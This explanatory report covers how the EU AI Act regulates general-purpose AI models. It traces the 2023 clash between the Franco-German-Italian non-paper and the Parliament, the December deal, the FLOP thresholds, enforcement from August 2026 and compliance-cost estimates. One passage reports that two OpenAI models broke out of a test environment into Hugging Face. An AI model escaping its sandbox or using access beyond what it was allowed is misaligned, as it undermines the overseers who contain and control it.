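# Transparency or Binding Obligations: How the EU Should Regulate the Largest General-Purpose AI Models

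## What is being argued about?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on AI. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which companies can build into many products. The best-known examples are OpenAI's GPT models, which power the chatbot ChatGPT. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) reports that how to regulate such models was among the most controversial points in the negotiations on the Act.

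Suppose a company has trained one of the most capable models in the world, and its own tests suggest that the model could help an attacker break into a hospital's computers. The law could require the company to disclose those tests and any precautions it took. Or it could require the company to take precautions by testing the model to a set standard, reducing the danger, and protecting the model from theft. Under either approach, lawmakers must also decide whether a regulator can compel the company with orders and fines or has to rely on its good will.

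In late 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy wanted developers to publish information under codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. The European Parliament wanted enforceable duties to test models and reduce their risks. The final Act requires developers of nearly all general-purpose models to disclose information and places further duties on developers of the most capable ones.

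### Why these models did not fit the original draft

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021), published a year and a half before ChatGPT, sorted specific uses of AI into four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. Uses at higher levels carried heavier duties. The current law, the AI Act, keeps this structure. According to the Commission's *AI Act* overview, software that sorts job applicants' CVs and credit scoring that can lead to someone being refused a loan are both high-risk, for instance, and social scoring is banned.

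This works well for a product with one job. The maker of a CV sorter knows that employers will use it for hiring and can prepare accordingly. But the same general-purpose model can rank applicants or suggest a recipe, and its developer cannot know during training which of these a customer will want. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (2023) noted, while the law was still a draft, that the notion of a system's purpose was one of its foundations, yet general-purpose systems have no particular intended purpose. Gstrein and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to assign them to any of the four levels.

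The Commission's draft therefore contained little about general-purpose models. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the Parliament added the rules on these models later, as *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) notes. The paper also points out that, oddly, these rules apply to models while the rest of the Act applies to AI systems. The difference matters throughout the debate. ChatGPT is a system, a finished product that people use. The GPT model inside it is a component that other companies can also build into their own products.

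There was also disagreement about whether the law should cover the underlying model at all. *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* (Genna, 2024) describes one camp that wanted rules only for products on the market and another that wanted rules for the whole production chain, with the model treated as a kind of wholesale input, much as in telecoms. According to TIME's *E.U.’s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members*, France proposed regulating these models regardless of their use when it chaired the Council in May 2022. But eighteen months later, it was one of the three governments resisting strict rules.

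What most people in 2023 called a "foundation model", the Act calls a "general-purpose AI model", meaning one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts if it can generate language, or turn text into images or video, and its training took more than 10^23 FLOP (arithmetic operations). A systemic-risk model is one whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times as much. The provider is the company that develops a model, or has someone develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name, even if the company is based in California. A downstream provider builds its own product on someone else's model. The AI Office, a part of the Commission, supervises the providers of general-purpose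 models.

### Who makes EU law

The Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a law, and the directly elected Parliament and the Council must both approve it. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) record confirms that the two had an equal say over the AI Act. Each first settles on its own version. Their representatives then negotiate a common text in closed meetings called trilogues, with the Commission mediating. Both institutions must still vote on the agreed text. Because the AI Act is a regulation, it applies directly in every member state, without national parliaments having to copy it into their own law.

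*An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) is a non-paper from the governments of Italy, France and Germany, dated 18 November 2023. A non-paper is an unofficial discussion document, which governments often circulate to influence a negotiation without submitting a formal position. This one was barely two pages long and had no legal status, but it carried weight because it came from the EU's three largest economies. Genna notes that four member states can be enough to block a decision under the Council's voting rules, so the three may have needed only one more.

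### What the law requires, and how firmly

The debate often merges two separate questions. The first is whether a developer has to disclose information or act on the risk itself. The second is how binding this is: a practice can be voluntary, legally required with no penalty for ignoring it, or legally required with a regulator able to punish failures. The EU's debate and legislation include an example of each of the six combinations.

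| | Voluntary | Required without penalty | Required with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developers' custom, in 2023, of publishing facts such as a model's number of parameters | The model card that France, Germany and Italy proposed, with no sanctions at first | The public summary of training content, since August 2026 |
| Action | Developers' custom, in 2023, of attacking their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming) | The duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, from August 2025 to August 2026 | The duty to protect a systemic-risk model with adequate cybersecurity, since August 2026 |

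The middle column, a law without penalties, describes the EU's position for a full year. The duties on providers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to investigate, order corrections and impose fines only a year later, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office can also demand documents and obtain access to a model to evaluate it. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so the right-hand column does not yet apply to some older models.

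The phrase "transparency or binding obligations" combines answers to two different questions. The first is what the law requires, where the opposite of transparency is action. The second is how firmly the law requires it, where the opposite of binding is voluntary. Transparency and binding obligations are not alternatives, because a duty to disclose can be as binding as a duty to test.

The phrase was a fair enough label for the two camps of 2023. The three governments largely favoured disclosure with no immediate penalty, while the Parliament wanted strict requirements with legal force. But a law-maker can also combine disclosure with fines, as the Act does for ordinary general-purpose models, or set strict expectations with no legal force. TIME reported that on 19 November 2023 the Commission floated something like the latter, a two-tier approach in which the most powerful models would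 face only an additional, non-binding code of conduct.

The non-paper shows how easily the two scales can be confused. It proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", in which the mandatory part was the model card, a short document on a model's functioning, abilities and limits. A governance body could check that developers produced the cards. Sanctions might follow later, but only after an impact assessment and only if developers repeatedly broke the transparency requirements and failed to correct the breaches. Outside observers have confused the scales too. Genna contrasts self-regulation with the Parliament's "binding obligations" and then describes the duties on ordinary models in the final Act as "mere transparency obligations", although those duties are also binding and a provider that ignores them now risks a fine.

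Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that regulators elsewhere had mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations on AI, whereas the EU opted for binding rules. The three governments asking to soften the EU's law did not object to binding rules in general. In their non-paper, they welcomed comprehensive regulation of AI systems but wanted the underlying models treated differently, arguing that the risk lies in how people apply AI and not in the technology.

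The line between disclosure and action is not always clear in practice. The non-paper gave red-teaming results as an example of what model cards would include. A developer has to run tests to have results to report, though it could instead disclose that it had run none. Article 53 of the Act sets out the duties for general-purpose models at large. Nearly all of them concern documents, but one requires providers to act by adopting a policy for complying with copyright law. Article 55 adds duties for systemic-risk models. Most of these require action, but one is a duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office, according to the text reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*.

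Duties to act depend on disclosure in another way, because a regulator has to find out whether the provider acted. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups and their co-signatories complained that the Act's most demanding obligations rely on providers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

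### Who receives the information

The official text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page lists several recipients for disclosures, with a different document for each.

The regulator gets the most information. A provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and on the results of its evaluations, and must give this to the AI Office on request. The European Commission says the documentation includes the model's architecture, training data, computing resources and energy consumption. Officials must keep the material confidential, including trade secrets.

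Downstream providers get a separate set of documents without having to ask. A company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model, for example, needs to know what the model can and cannot do, both to make the tool work and to meet its own duties under the Act. The model's provider may protect its trade secrets in these documents.

Article 53 requires companies to publish only a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train the model. A novelist can learn something from this summary about whether a company trained on books like hers, but it doesn't include the results of the company's tests for dangerous abilities.

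A law can make a model far more transparent to an official in Brussels while a journalist or an academic sees almost nothing new. In 2023 the three governments wrote that developers should make model cards available, but did not specify to whom. They also mentioned the flow of information along the value chain, which suggests business customers at least as much as citizens. Information can also reach the public without being reported to the regulator. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

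### The labelling rules are something else

The Act also uses "transparency" for the rules in Article 50, which have little to do with the dispute over powerful models. According to the European Commission's *Article 50* page, a chatbot's provider must ensure that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. Providers of systems that generate text, images, sound or video must mark the output so that software can detect that AI made it. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial.

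The transparency rules in Article 50 of the AI Act apply to finished AI systems and their outputs. Under these rules, people who look at a picture or type into a chat window receive some information, but not about how the developer tested the underlying model. National authorities do most of the enforcement and the AI Office has a limited role, according to the European Commission's page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The rules also have their own voluntary code on labelling, separate from the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models. More than 180 organisations had signed the labelling code by early August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

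The labelling rules are easy to confuse with the transparency duties of model providers because they started to apply on 2 August 2026, the same day the Commission gained its enforcement powers over those providers. A headline from that week about "new transparency rules" almost certainly refers to the rules for chatbots and deepfakes. In this report, a transparency duty means a duty to document or disclose information about a model.

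### Timeline

- 21 April 2021: The Commission proposes the AI Act, with duties that depend on how people use AI.
- 14 June 2023: The Parliament adopts its version, which would regulate all foundation models.
- 18 November 2023: France, Germany and Italy circulate their non-paper.
- 8 December 2023: Negotiators reach a political deal after a session that Gstrein and colleagues put at 36 hours.
- 1 August 2024: The AI Act enters into force.
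- July 2025: The Commission publishes the Code of Practice, a voluntary document through which providers can show that they comply.
- 2 August 2025: The duties for general-purpose models begin to apply, without fines.
- 2 August 2026: The Commission gains the power to enforce those duties, including through fines.

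## What did each side propose in 2023, and how was it settled?

The Council took up general-purpose AI before the Parliament did. It started with a 2021 draft from Slovenia, which then held the Council's six-month rotating presidency. The draft left out general-purpose AI unless someone sold or used it for a purpose that the law already regulated, according to *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* (Kohn and van Neerven, 2023). France reversed this exclusion when it took over the presidency in 2022. On 6 December 2022, under the Czech presidency, the governments unanimously adopted a negotiating position.

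Under that position, some of the requirements for high-risk systems would also have applied to general-purpose systems that could end up in a high-risk use, such as sorting job applicants. Futurium's *Council of EU* explains that these requirements would not have applied directly, and that the Commission would later specify how they applied in an implementing act, a set of detailed rules. Creative Commons' *As European Council Adopts AI Act Position, Questions Remain on GPAI* (2022) criticized this approach for leaving many questions open. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* points out that a provider could also have avoided the requirements by ruling out high-risk uses in its terms. The same article suggests that the delay suited the governments, because they already disagreed and could put off the argument.

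### The Parliament's text of June 2023

OpenAI had released ChatGPT only days before the Council settled its position. The Parliament had another six months to react. On 14 June 2023 it adopted its own version of the AI Act by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to SCL's *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023).

This version introduced the term "foundation model" into the draft law. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament’s AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* gives the definition: a model "trained on broad data at scale", designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. There was no size threshold, so a modest model from a start-up would have had the same basic duties as GPT-4. Going by the summaries in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* and by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the new Article 28b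 would have required every provider to:

- identify the risks it could foresee, whether to people's health, safety and rights or to the environment, democracy and the rule of law, reduce them through design and testing, involve independent experts, and document the risks it could not remove
- meet standards for the governance of its training data
- achieve appropriate levels of performance, predictability, safety and cybersecurity
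- meet sustainability standards
- give downstream providers the information they needed to comply with the law themselves
- register the model in an EU database.

Providers of generative models would also have had to disclose that content was AI-generated, design the model not to produce illegal content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in the training data. The law firm Fieldfisher notes in *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI* that all this would have had to be in place before release.

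The Parliament also wanted a good deal of disclosure, but its main requirement was that developers find and reduce risks. They would have had to test a model whatever their customers planned to do with it, whereas the Council's version would have let a developer leave the hiring risks to others by writing "not for recruitment" into its terms.

### Two tiers, and the breakdown in November

Negotiations between the institutions began on the evening of the Parliament's vote. The first three trilogues, in June, July and early October, dealt mostly with easier parts of the Act. Several governments thought the Parliament's rules for models were too broad, and the Commission suggested the two-tier approach as a compromise. TIME attributes this account to a European Parliament official.

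Spain chaired the Council in the second half of 2023 and had to turn the idea into law. Its notes to the other governments share a title, so only their dates tell them apart. The note of 17 October, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), described possible compromises but did not yet draft any articles. It singled out "very capable" foundation models, which the regulator would identify mainly by training compute. A provider could argue that its model did not belong in the group despite exceeding the compute threshold, and the regulator could, in exceptional cases, add a model below the threshold.

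Other duties depended on how many people used a product. General-purpose systems with at least 10,000 business users or 45 million end users would have had to undergo regular attacks by outside testers vetted by the new AI Office. Their providers would also have had to run a system for assessing and reducing risks. The AI Office could have suspended a model as a last resort, and might have funded some of its staff through levies on the largest providers.

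Kohn and van Neerven write that after the fourth trilogue, on 24 October, a deal on tiers seemed within reach, and that the Parliament had given up its plan for uniform rules. According to the Council of the EU note of 24 November, however, the negotiators explored the options for foundation models but agreed on nothing.

Spain followed up with a draft on 5 November that would have required all providers of foundation models to supply technical documentation and show that they complied with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models would also have had to register them, assess their systemic risks and submit to audits. Two days later, Spain proposed giving the Commission exclusive power to investigate and enforce some of these duties, as Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) reports. The main dispute at this point was over who would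 define "most powerful". The Council wanted the Commission to do it within 18 months of the law taking effect, while the Parliament wanted the criteria in the Act itself.

The Council then split. On 9 November, in the working party where national officials prepare its position on telecoms and digital policy, France, Germany and Italy opposed any rules for foundation models. The Parliament's negotiators responded by walking out of a meeting two hours early. Kohn and van Neerven place both events in a single meeting, but Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, dated the walkout to a Friday, which would be 10 November, in an interview for IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*. The later date is more plausible, since the Parliament has no seat in a Council working party. Zenner said that on that Friday he would have put the chance of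 the Act passing at 0 or 10 percent.

Some MEPs began to consider ways around the problem. Brando Benifei, one of the two MEPs leading the negotiations, said on 15 November that moving the rules from the Act to later implementing acts might unblock the talks. He called this "not the desired scenario", according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*.

### What the non-paper asked for

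The three governments put their objections in writing on 18 November, but Fortune (2023) reported that other EU countries still supported regulating the models.

Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation* reproduces the full non-paper. In it, the three governments argued that because the law covers "the application of AI and not the technology as such", it should distinguish models from general-purpose AI systems and regulate the systems. A company that built a hiring tool on GPT-4 would have had legal duties for that tool, while OpenAI, as the developer of GPT-4, would have had very few.

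For the models themselves, the three governments opposed "untested norms" and proposed codes of conduct "in the meantime". That wording suggests a temporary arrangement, but they set no date for replacing it. The codes could follow the principles agreed in the G7's Hiroshima process and the part of the draft AI Act that already dealt with voluntary codes. Their aims went a little beyond disclosure, because the governments also wanted them to ensure "the security of the foundation models against abuse".

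They rejected the two-tier approach in a single sentence. In practice, this meant that even the most capable model in the world would face only a model card and a code of conduct, though the sentence is easy to misread as a demand that all models be regulated equally strictly.

The only mandatory part of the scheme was a model card, which developers would have to write and make available for each foundation model. As examples of what it should contain, the governments listed the number of parameters, the intended use, the results of studies on bias, and red-teaming for security, all taken from existing industry practice.

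Nearly everything else was optional or undecided. An AI governance body "could" help to write guidelines and "could" check the cards. Companies would have an easy way to report a competitor that broke the code, and the authority "should" make suspected violations public. Publicity could put some pressure on companies, since they may care about their reputations well before anyone fines them. But the non-paper didn't require the body to examine any model or give it the power to order changes.

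Sanctions were even further off, since they required repeated, uncorrected breaches, an impact assessment, an observation period whose length was still to be set, and someone to report the breaches. Even then, the governments wrote only that a sanction system "could" follow. Only breaches of the transparency requirement counted. The developer in the earlier example, whose tests suggest that its model could help someone break into a hospital's computers, would have met the one mandatory requirement by publishing an honest model card, even if it released the model unchanged. It might have broken the code's provisions on security against abuse, but the non-paper proposed no future penalty for that.

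### The Commission's text and the way back

The Commission circulated a compromise the next day, 19 November. It kept the two tiers that the three governments had just rejected, but it also would have required providers of all general-purpose models to publish or supply model cards, the governments' main instrument. It replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model".

Accounts of the rules for the top tier differ. TIME, which had seen the text, reported only a non-binding code of conduct. Kohn and van Neerven also describe the codes as non-binding, but write that models with systemic risk would have had extra monitoring obligations. On either account, the proposal differed greatly from the Parliament's text, and Kohn and van Neerven found no mention of sanctions in the proposal.

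Remarks by two MEPs in these weeks show how far apart the sides were, though neither was about the Commission's text. On 14 November, before either document existed, Kim van Sparrentak of the Dutch party GroenLinks told TIME that the Council seemed to want "basically nothing for the smaller models and transparency, perhaps, for the bigger ones". She called this an "absolute no go". Voss wrote on X that the Parliament could not accept the French, German and Italian proposal.

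Negotiators discussed the Commission's text on 21 November without agreeing on it. By 27 November the Parliament had a clearer counter-offer, which Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* sets out. The Parliament would accept a code of conduct only alongside legal duties. All providers would have to give technical information to the companies building on their models. Providers of models with systemic risks would also face binding rules on cybersecurity, evaluation, testing and environmental impact. The Spanish presidency replied that it did not intend to go beyond codes.

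Its paper of the following day, a Council of the EU note dated 28 November, did go further, at least on a plain reading. Its draft articles said that providers of models with systemic risk "shall" assess and mitigate those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. Every provider of a general-purpose model would have had to evaluate it using state-of-the-art methods. Providers could show compliance by following a code approved by the Commission or by other adequate means. The Commission would have been able to demand documents, test models, require a provider to withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines, though the draft left their percentage blank.

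The Spanish presidency described all this to the governments as "only very limited obligations". It may have believed this, or it may have been trying to win over France, Germany and Italy. The threshold was generous to developers, since the draft presumed high-impact capabilities only above 10^26 FLOP. Another criterion was whether a model had at least 10,000 business users. On 29 November and 1 December, the member states' ambassadors gave Spain a revised mandate to negotiate.

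### The December deal

The final trilogue opened on 6 December. The European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), a new draft dated the same day, lowered the threshold to 10^25 FLOP. It added a duty to attack the model deliberately to find and reduce systemic risks, but limited the duty to evaluate models to providers in the top tier. These changes widened the gap between the tiers.

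The negotiators settled the rules on models during the first session, which lasted 22 hours. They spent Friday 8 December on police use of AI and national security, and finished shortly before midnight. Agence Europe judged that the Parliament's approach "seems to have prevailed" on models, whereas the Council had the upper hand on security. Dragoș Tudorache, who led the negotiations for the Parliament with Benifei, had told the IAPP's conference in November that the main disputes were interlinked and needed solving in parallel. His remark is consistent with the two sides having traded concessions on models and security, but it is far from proof that they did.

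| | Models covered | Disclosure | Testing and mitigation | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament, 14 June 2023 | All foundation models, with extra duties for generative ones | Documentation for downstream providers, registration, summary of copyrighted training data | Required for all, with independent experts involved | Fines |
| Non-paper, 18 November | All foundation models, with no tiers | Mandatory model card | Left to codes of conduct | None at first; possible later for repeated, uncorrected breaches of transparency requirements |
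| Commission, 19 November | All general-purpose models, with a top tier for systemic risk | Mandatory model card | Non-binding code for the top tier, perhaps with monitoring duties | None mentioned |
| Final deal, 8 December | All general-purpose models, with a top tier presumed above 10^25 FLOP and partial exemptions for open-source models below it | Technical documentation, information for downstream providers, public summary of training content | Required for the top tier only | Fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, but none in the first year |

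The Parliament secured duties in the law itself to test the most capable models and reduce their risks, backed by a regulator and fines. This was what the three governments had most firmly opposed. The compute threshold was a compromise. At 10^25, it was higher than the Parliament had first wanted and lower than the 10^26 in the Council's mandate, according to the Council of the EU note of 26 January 2024. A tenfold difference in compute can decide whether a whole generation of models falls into the stricter tier.

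The Parliament gave up nearly everything it had wanted for models below the threshold. The deal dropped its proposed duties to reduce risks, involve independent experts and secure the model, and kept only those on documentation and copyright. In *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, written two days after the deal, Hacker (2023) called these minimum standards "extremely toothless", although he thought the rules for the top tier "fairly comprehensive and good". To his knowledge, only GPT-4, potentially Google's Gemini, and perhaps one or two other models were above the threshold. He wanted to lower it to 10^24, which he said would also bring in GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard.

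The three governments therefore lost less than the headlines suggested. They failed to keep the law from covering models, to prevent a second tier or to postpone sanctions indefinitely. But by Hacker's count, the strict rules covered a handful of models, and the ones he named were American. For other models, the result resembled an enforceable version of the model card. The Commission's draft included a footnote about adding a reference to model cards as a way to provide the documentation. The year without fines also resembled the observation period in the non-paper but, importantly, it had a fixed end.

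The deal also kept the codes, which the non-paper had proposed in place of legal duties, but made them a way for providers to show that they had met those duties. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes political agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act* said that codes of practice, written with help from industry, scientists and civil society, would put the "additional binding obligations" into operation. If nobody produced an adequate code, the Commission could set common rules itself. The law therefore fixed the duty to mitigate systemic risk, but much of what that duty would mean in practice was still to be written, with the companies' help.

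President Macron, who had said in October that he did not want "regulation that would stifle innovation", was not satisfied with the deal. In a speech in Toulouse on 11 December, three days after it was reached, he warned that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented. But no blocking minority formed in the Council, and the Act entered into force in August 2024.

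## What is the case for asking only for transparency?

The three governments gave their reasons only briefly, but companies, trade associations and some researchers had been making the same case at greater length since the spring of 2023. They argued that the danger comes from how people use a model, that nobody yet knew enough to write a good safety rule for models, and that fixed duties would hurt European developers most. Some added that disclosure could achieve much of what binding rules would, for far less money.

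Many supporters of transparency wanted more than disclosure. *Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter from some 150 European executives in June 2023, attacked the Parliament's rules for foundation models, but it also listed safety testing before a model's release among the requirements that "must be enforced".

### Who was making the case

Two start-ups did much of the lobbying. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a campaign group that opposes corporate influence in Brussels, reports that the Paris company Mistral AI had 22 employees and met the head of the Commission's digital department just over two months after its founding. Cédric O, who led its lobbying, was France's digital minister until 2022 and said while in office that "we need more regulation". The group adds that his shares in Mistral reportedly earned him €23 million.

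The same group counted 12 meetings between Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg company, and German ministers and state secretaries from June to November 2023. *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (Meyer, 2023) describes the German government as an enthusiastic supporter of the company, whose investors included SAP and Bosch. France and Germany each had a national champion to protect, and both governments said openly that they wanted a European AI industry.

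Corporate Europe Observatory goes further and suggests that Mistral did the "dirty work" of Big Tech. It points to Mistral's partnership with Microsoft, announced in February 2024, two months after the deal on the Act. Some Green MEPs asked the Commission to look into the partnership, but their request does not show that the suggestion is true. The large American companies also lobbied in their own names. In October 2023 Google (2023) circulated a paper against tiers that made much the same argument as Mistral.

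These interests are a reason to check the arguments closely, but they don't make the arguments wrong. The other side had interests too. Meyer notes that Europe's creative industries wanted rules for models largely to find out what training data the developers had used.

### "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage"

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, argued for regulating the uses of foundation models rather than the models themselves. In a statement that Willison (2023) reproduces, he compared a foundation model to an engine and to the programming language C. People write malware in C, he said, but the law bans the malware rather than the language, and companies strengthen their networks. A month earlier, he had called Mistral's models "middleware" and said that the developers who build applications with them are responsible for safety, according to Sifted's *It is up to developers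 — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023). Aleph Alpha also lobbied for rules that cover only applications, Corporate Europe Observatory reports.

This is a good argument for ordinary products. A company that sells medical software built on Mistral's model knows who the patients are and how a mistake would affect them, while Mistral does not. A law on applications puts the duty on the company best placed to see the risk. Mistral also expected product-safety rules to create competitive pressure for safe applications, according to a summary on the site Best of AI. Application makers would presumably prefer models that made compliance easier, so some of the pressure would reach model developers without any law aimed at them.

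But the AI Act's duties for application makers don't apply to a criminal who misuses a model. Hacker, in Verfassungsblog (2023), lists malware and help with biological or chemical terrorism among the dangers of models without strict safeguards. Someone can ask a general chatbot for either, so a list of high-risk products won't cover these dangers. The comparison with the programming language C also fails here, because C doesn't write malware for its user and a capable model might. The developer decides in training what the model will refuse to do, and only the developer can secure its servers against someone copying the model. Hacker adds that poor security in a model carries over to the products other companies build on it.

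The argument is also incomplete for lawful uses. A company that builds on someone else's model can test its own product, but it can't easily see how the model came to behave as it does. Stanford CRFM (2023), a university centre that studies foundation models, called it "myopic" to place every burden on application developers, since the model's provider often has the bargaining power to shape the contract. Even the German AI Association (2023), which backed the three governments, warned that members that use models in high-risk products face a liability risk they cannot manage without good documentation. *A law for foundation models* calls the models "mouldable digital plasticine" and objects that a fixed list of uses is too static for them.

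Mensch's argument thus holds for most uses of AI, where better documentation would solve much of the application maker's problem. It is weakest for deliberate misuse and theft, the dangers that most concern people about the largest models, because documentation would do little to stop criminals.

### Too early to write the rule

The three governments' objection to "untested norms" drew on a real weakness in the science. *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a joint statement by the European AI Forum, Aleph Alpha and two other start-ups, called evaluating these models and reducing their risks "currently an unsolved question". It said the main reason was that developers published too little about their code, data, training and tests for anyone else to work out good methods.

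If that is right, a law that fixes the tests too early may require companies to measure the wrong things, and it would be slow to correct. The executives made a similar point in their letter. They thought Europe knew "very little about the real risks" of generative AI, and wanted the law to state broad principles while an expert EU body worked out the details and kept them up to date.

The forum also opposed using training compute to divide models into tiers. It argued that a large number of operations shows that a model is large rather than dangerous, and that any fixed threshold would soon need updating. Google made a similar argument about size and popularity.

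Some independent evidence supports the worry about immature methods. Three months after the deal, the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, found that "vital problems" remained in technical standards for AI despite their growing number, and it listed risk assessment first.

The problem with gathering information first is that much of it comes from testing. The forum seems to have accepted this, because its plan required more than documentation. Every developer would have had to attack its own model to look for weaknesses. A developer that kept its model closed would also have had to let outside testers attack it before release, run a system for assessing and reducing risks, and undergo independent audits after release. Only developers that published the model, its documentation and a guide to responsible use would have been exempt from these extra duties.

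Aleph Alpha, one of the leading opponents of rules for models, endorsed a plan for outside testing and audits, at least for competitors such as OpenAI. The exemption for open models is harder to defend on safety grounds. Publishing a model lets independent researchers study it, but it also lets anyone remove the safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw the model afterwards.

Developers had also begun to work out methods without waiting for the law. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* searches public documents from more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, for passages relevant to each safety measure in a draft of the Code. The paper notes that a matching passage does not show legal compliance, but the overlap does suggest that the EU did not invent the measures. The EU then left the details to the Code. CSET, a research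 centre at Georgetown University, calls the Code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. A general legal duty with adaptable guidance is close to what the executives had asked for. Uncertainty about methods was a good reason not to write particular tests into the Act, but a much weaker reason to have no duty to test.

### The burden on European companies

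The executives feared that heavy rules would drive innovative companies abroad and lead investors to withdraw from European models, creating what they called a "critical productivity gap" between Europe and the United States. The chief executives of Siemens, Renault and Deutsche Telekom signed, as did Cédric O and all three founders of Mistral. So did Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist of Meta, a large American company. The law professor Hacker also signed, which is more surprising because he would complain in December that the final rules for smaller models were toothless.

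Robert Habeck, Germany's economy minister, called for "innovation-friendly regulation on AI, including general purpose AI" after meeting his French and Italian counterparts in October. On 17 November, a day before the date on the non-paper, Table.Media reported that the main German and French industry associations, BDI and MEDEF, had written to the negotiators to oppose the two-tier approach. Jonas Andrulis, the founder of the start-up Aleph Alpha, said in Bloomberg Law's *Aleph Alpha CEO Warns Big Tech May Use Dominance to Control AI* (2024) that the Act risked diverting founders' energy from innovation to compliance.

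LAION, a German non-profit that works on open-source AI, wrote to members of the Parliament in April 2023 with support from several well-known scientists. Hahn reports in *Top researchers on the AI Act* that they feared a "point of no return", after which Europe would only consume technology from elsewhere and its companies would depend on American suppliers. They were open to regulation, provided it was proportionate and left room for open-source research.

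Much compliance work costs about the same for a company with 22 employees as for one with 20,000, so the smaller company spends a larger share of its budget on it. This was a strong objection to the Parliament's text of June 2023, which had no size threshold.

The argument was much weaker against a law with tiers. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) counted six private companies with models above 10^24 FLOP, none of them European. At 10^25, the threshold in the final deal, it found only OpenAI and perhaps Inflection, another American company. A strict top tier would therefore have burdened the companies that Mistral and Aleph Alpha were trying to catch, but the three governments and the two industry associations still opposed it. They may have been thinking ahead to European models of that size. For such cases, the Mozilla Foundation proposed letting a small company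 or non-profit apply for a waiver from some duties when it released an advanced open-source model.

Rules for applications alone also burden small European companies. CFG, a Brussels think tank, pointed out that such rules would fall mainly on smaller businesses while a handful of large developers regulated themselves. The German AI Association noted that far more companies use models than develop them, and that many of those using them have few resources for compliance.

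Google's opposition to tiers is some evidence that it did not expect to benefit from them. But it isn't conclusive, because a company can dislike a rule and still comply with it more easily than its rivals do.

### What compliance would have cost

ITPro's *European AI startups risk being "regulated out of existence"* cites Commission data suggesting that launching a single AI product could cost a small or medium-sized business about €300,000. That figure is for a company selling one product, so it is weak evidence of the costs facing the developer of a large model.

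The Future Society, a non-profit that wanted stricter rules, estimated the cost for models themselves. It took the Parliament's Article 28b, the heaviest version on the table, and counted only the additional work, leaving out the tests that developers already ran. Its estimate for GPT-4 works like this:

- **Internal evaluation:** five extra staff on San Francisco salaries, three of them at €200,000 a year and two at about €425,000, for 4.2 months. That comes to about €507,000.
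- **External evaluation:** about €161,000. This covers outside experts at $3,000 a day, the provider's staff who support them, fixed fees, and a 75 percent chance that the model fails the first time and needs a second evaluation.
- **Documentation and quality management:** a flat €360,000, adapted from the Commission's own estimates for high-risk systems.

Compliance would have cost about €1.03 million in total, adding about 0.22 percent to the roughly €457 million that The Future Society estimated was needed to build GPT-4. That investment included €289 million for chips, €124 million for other hardware, €41 million for a year's salaries and €2 million for energy.

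| Training compute | Investment in the model | Added compliance cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| GPT-4, about 2 × 10^25 FLOP | €457 million | €1.03 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

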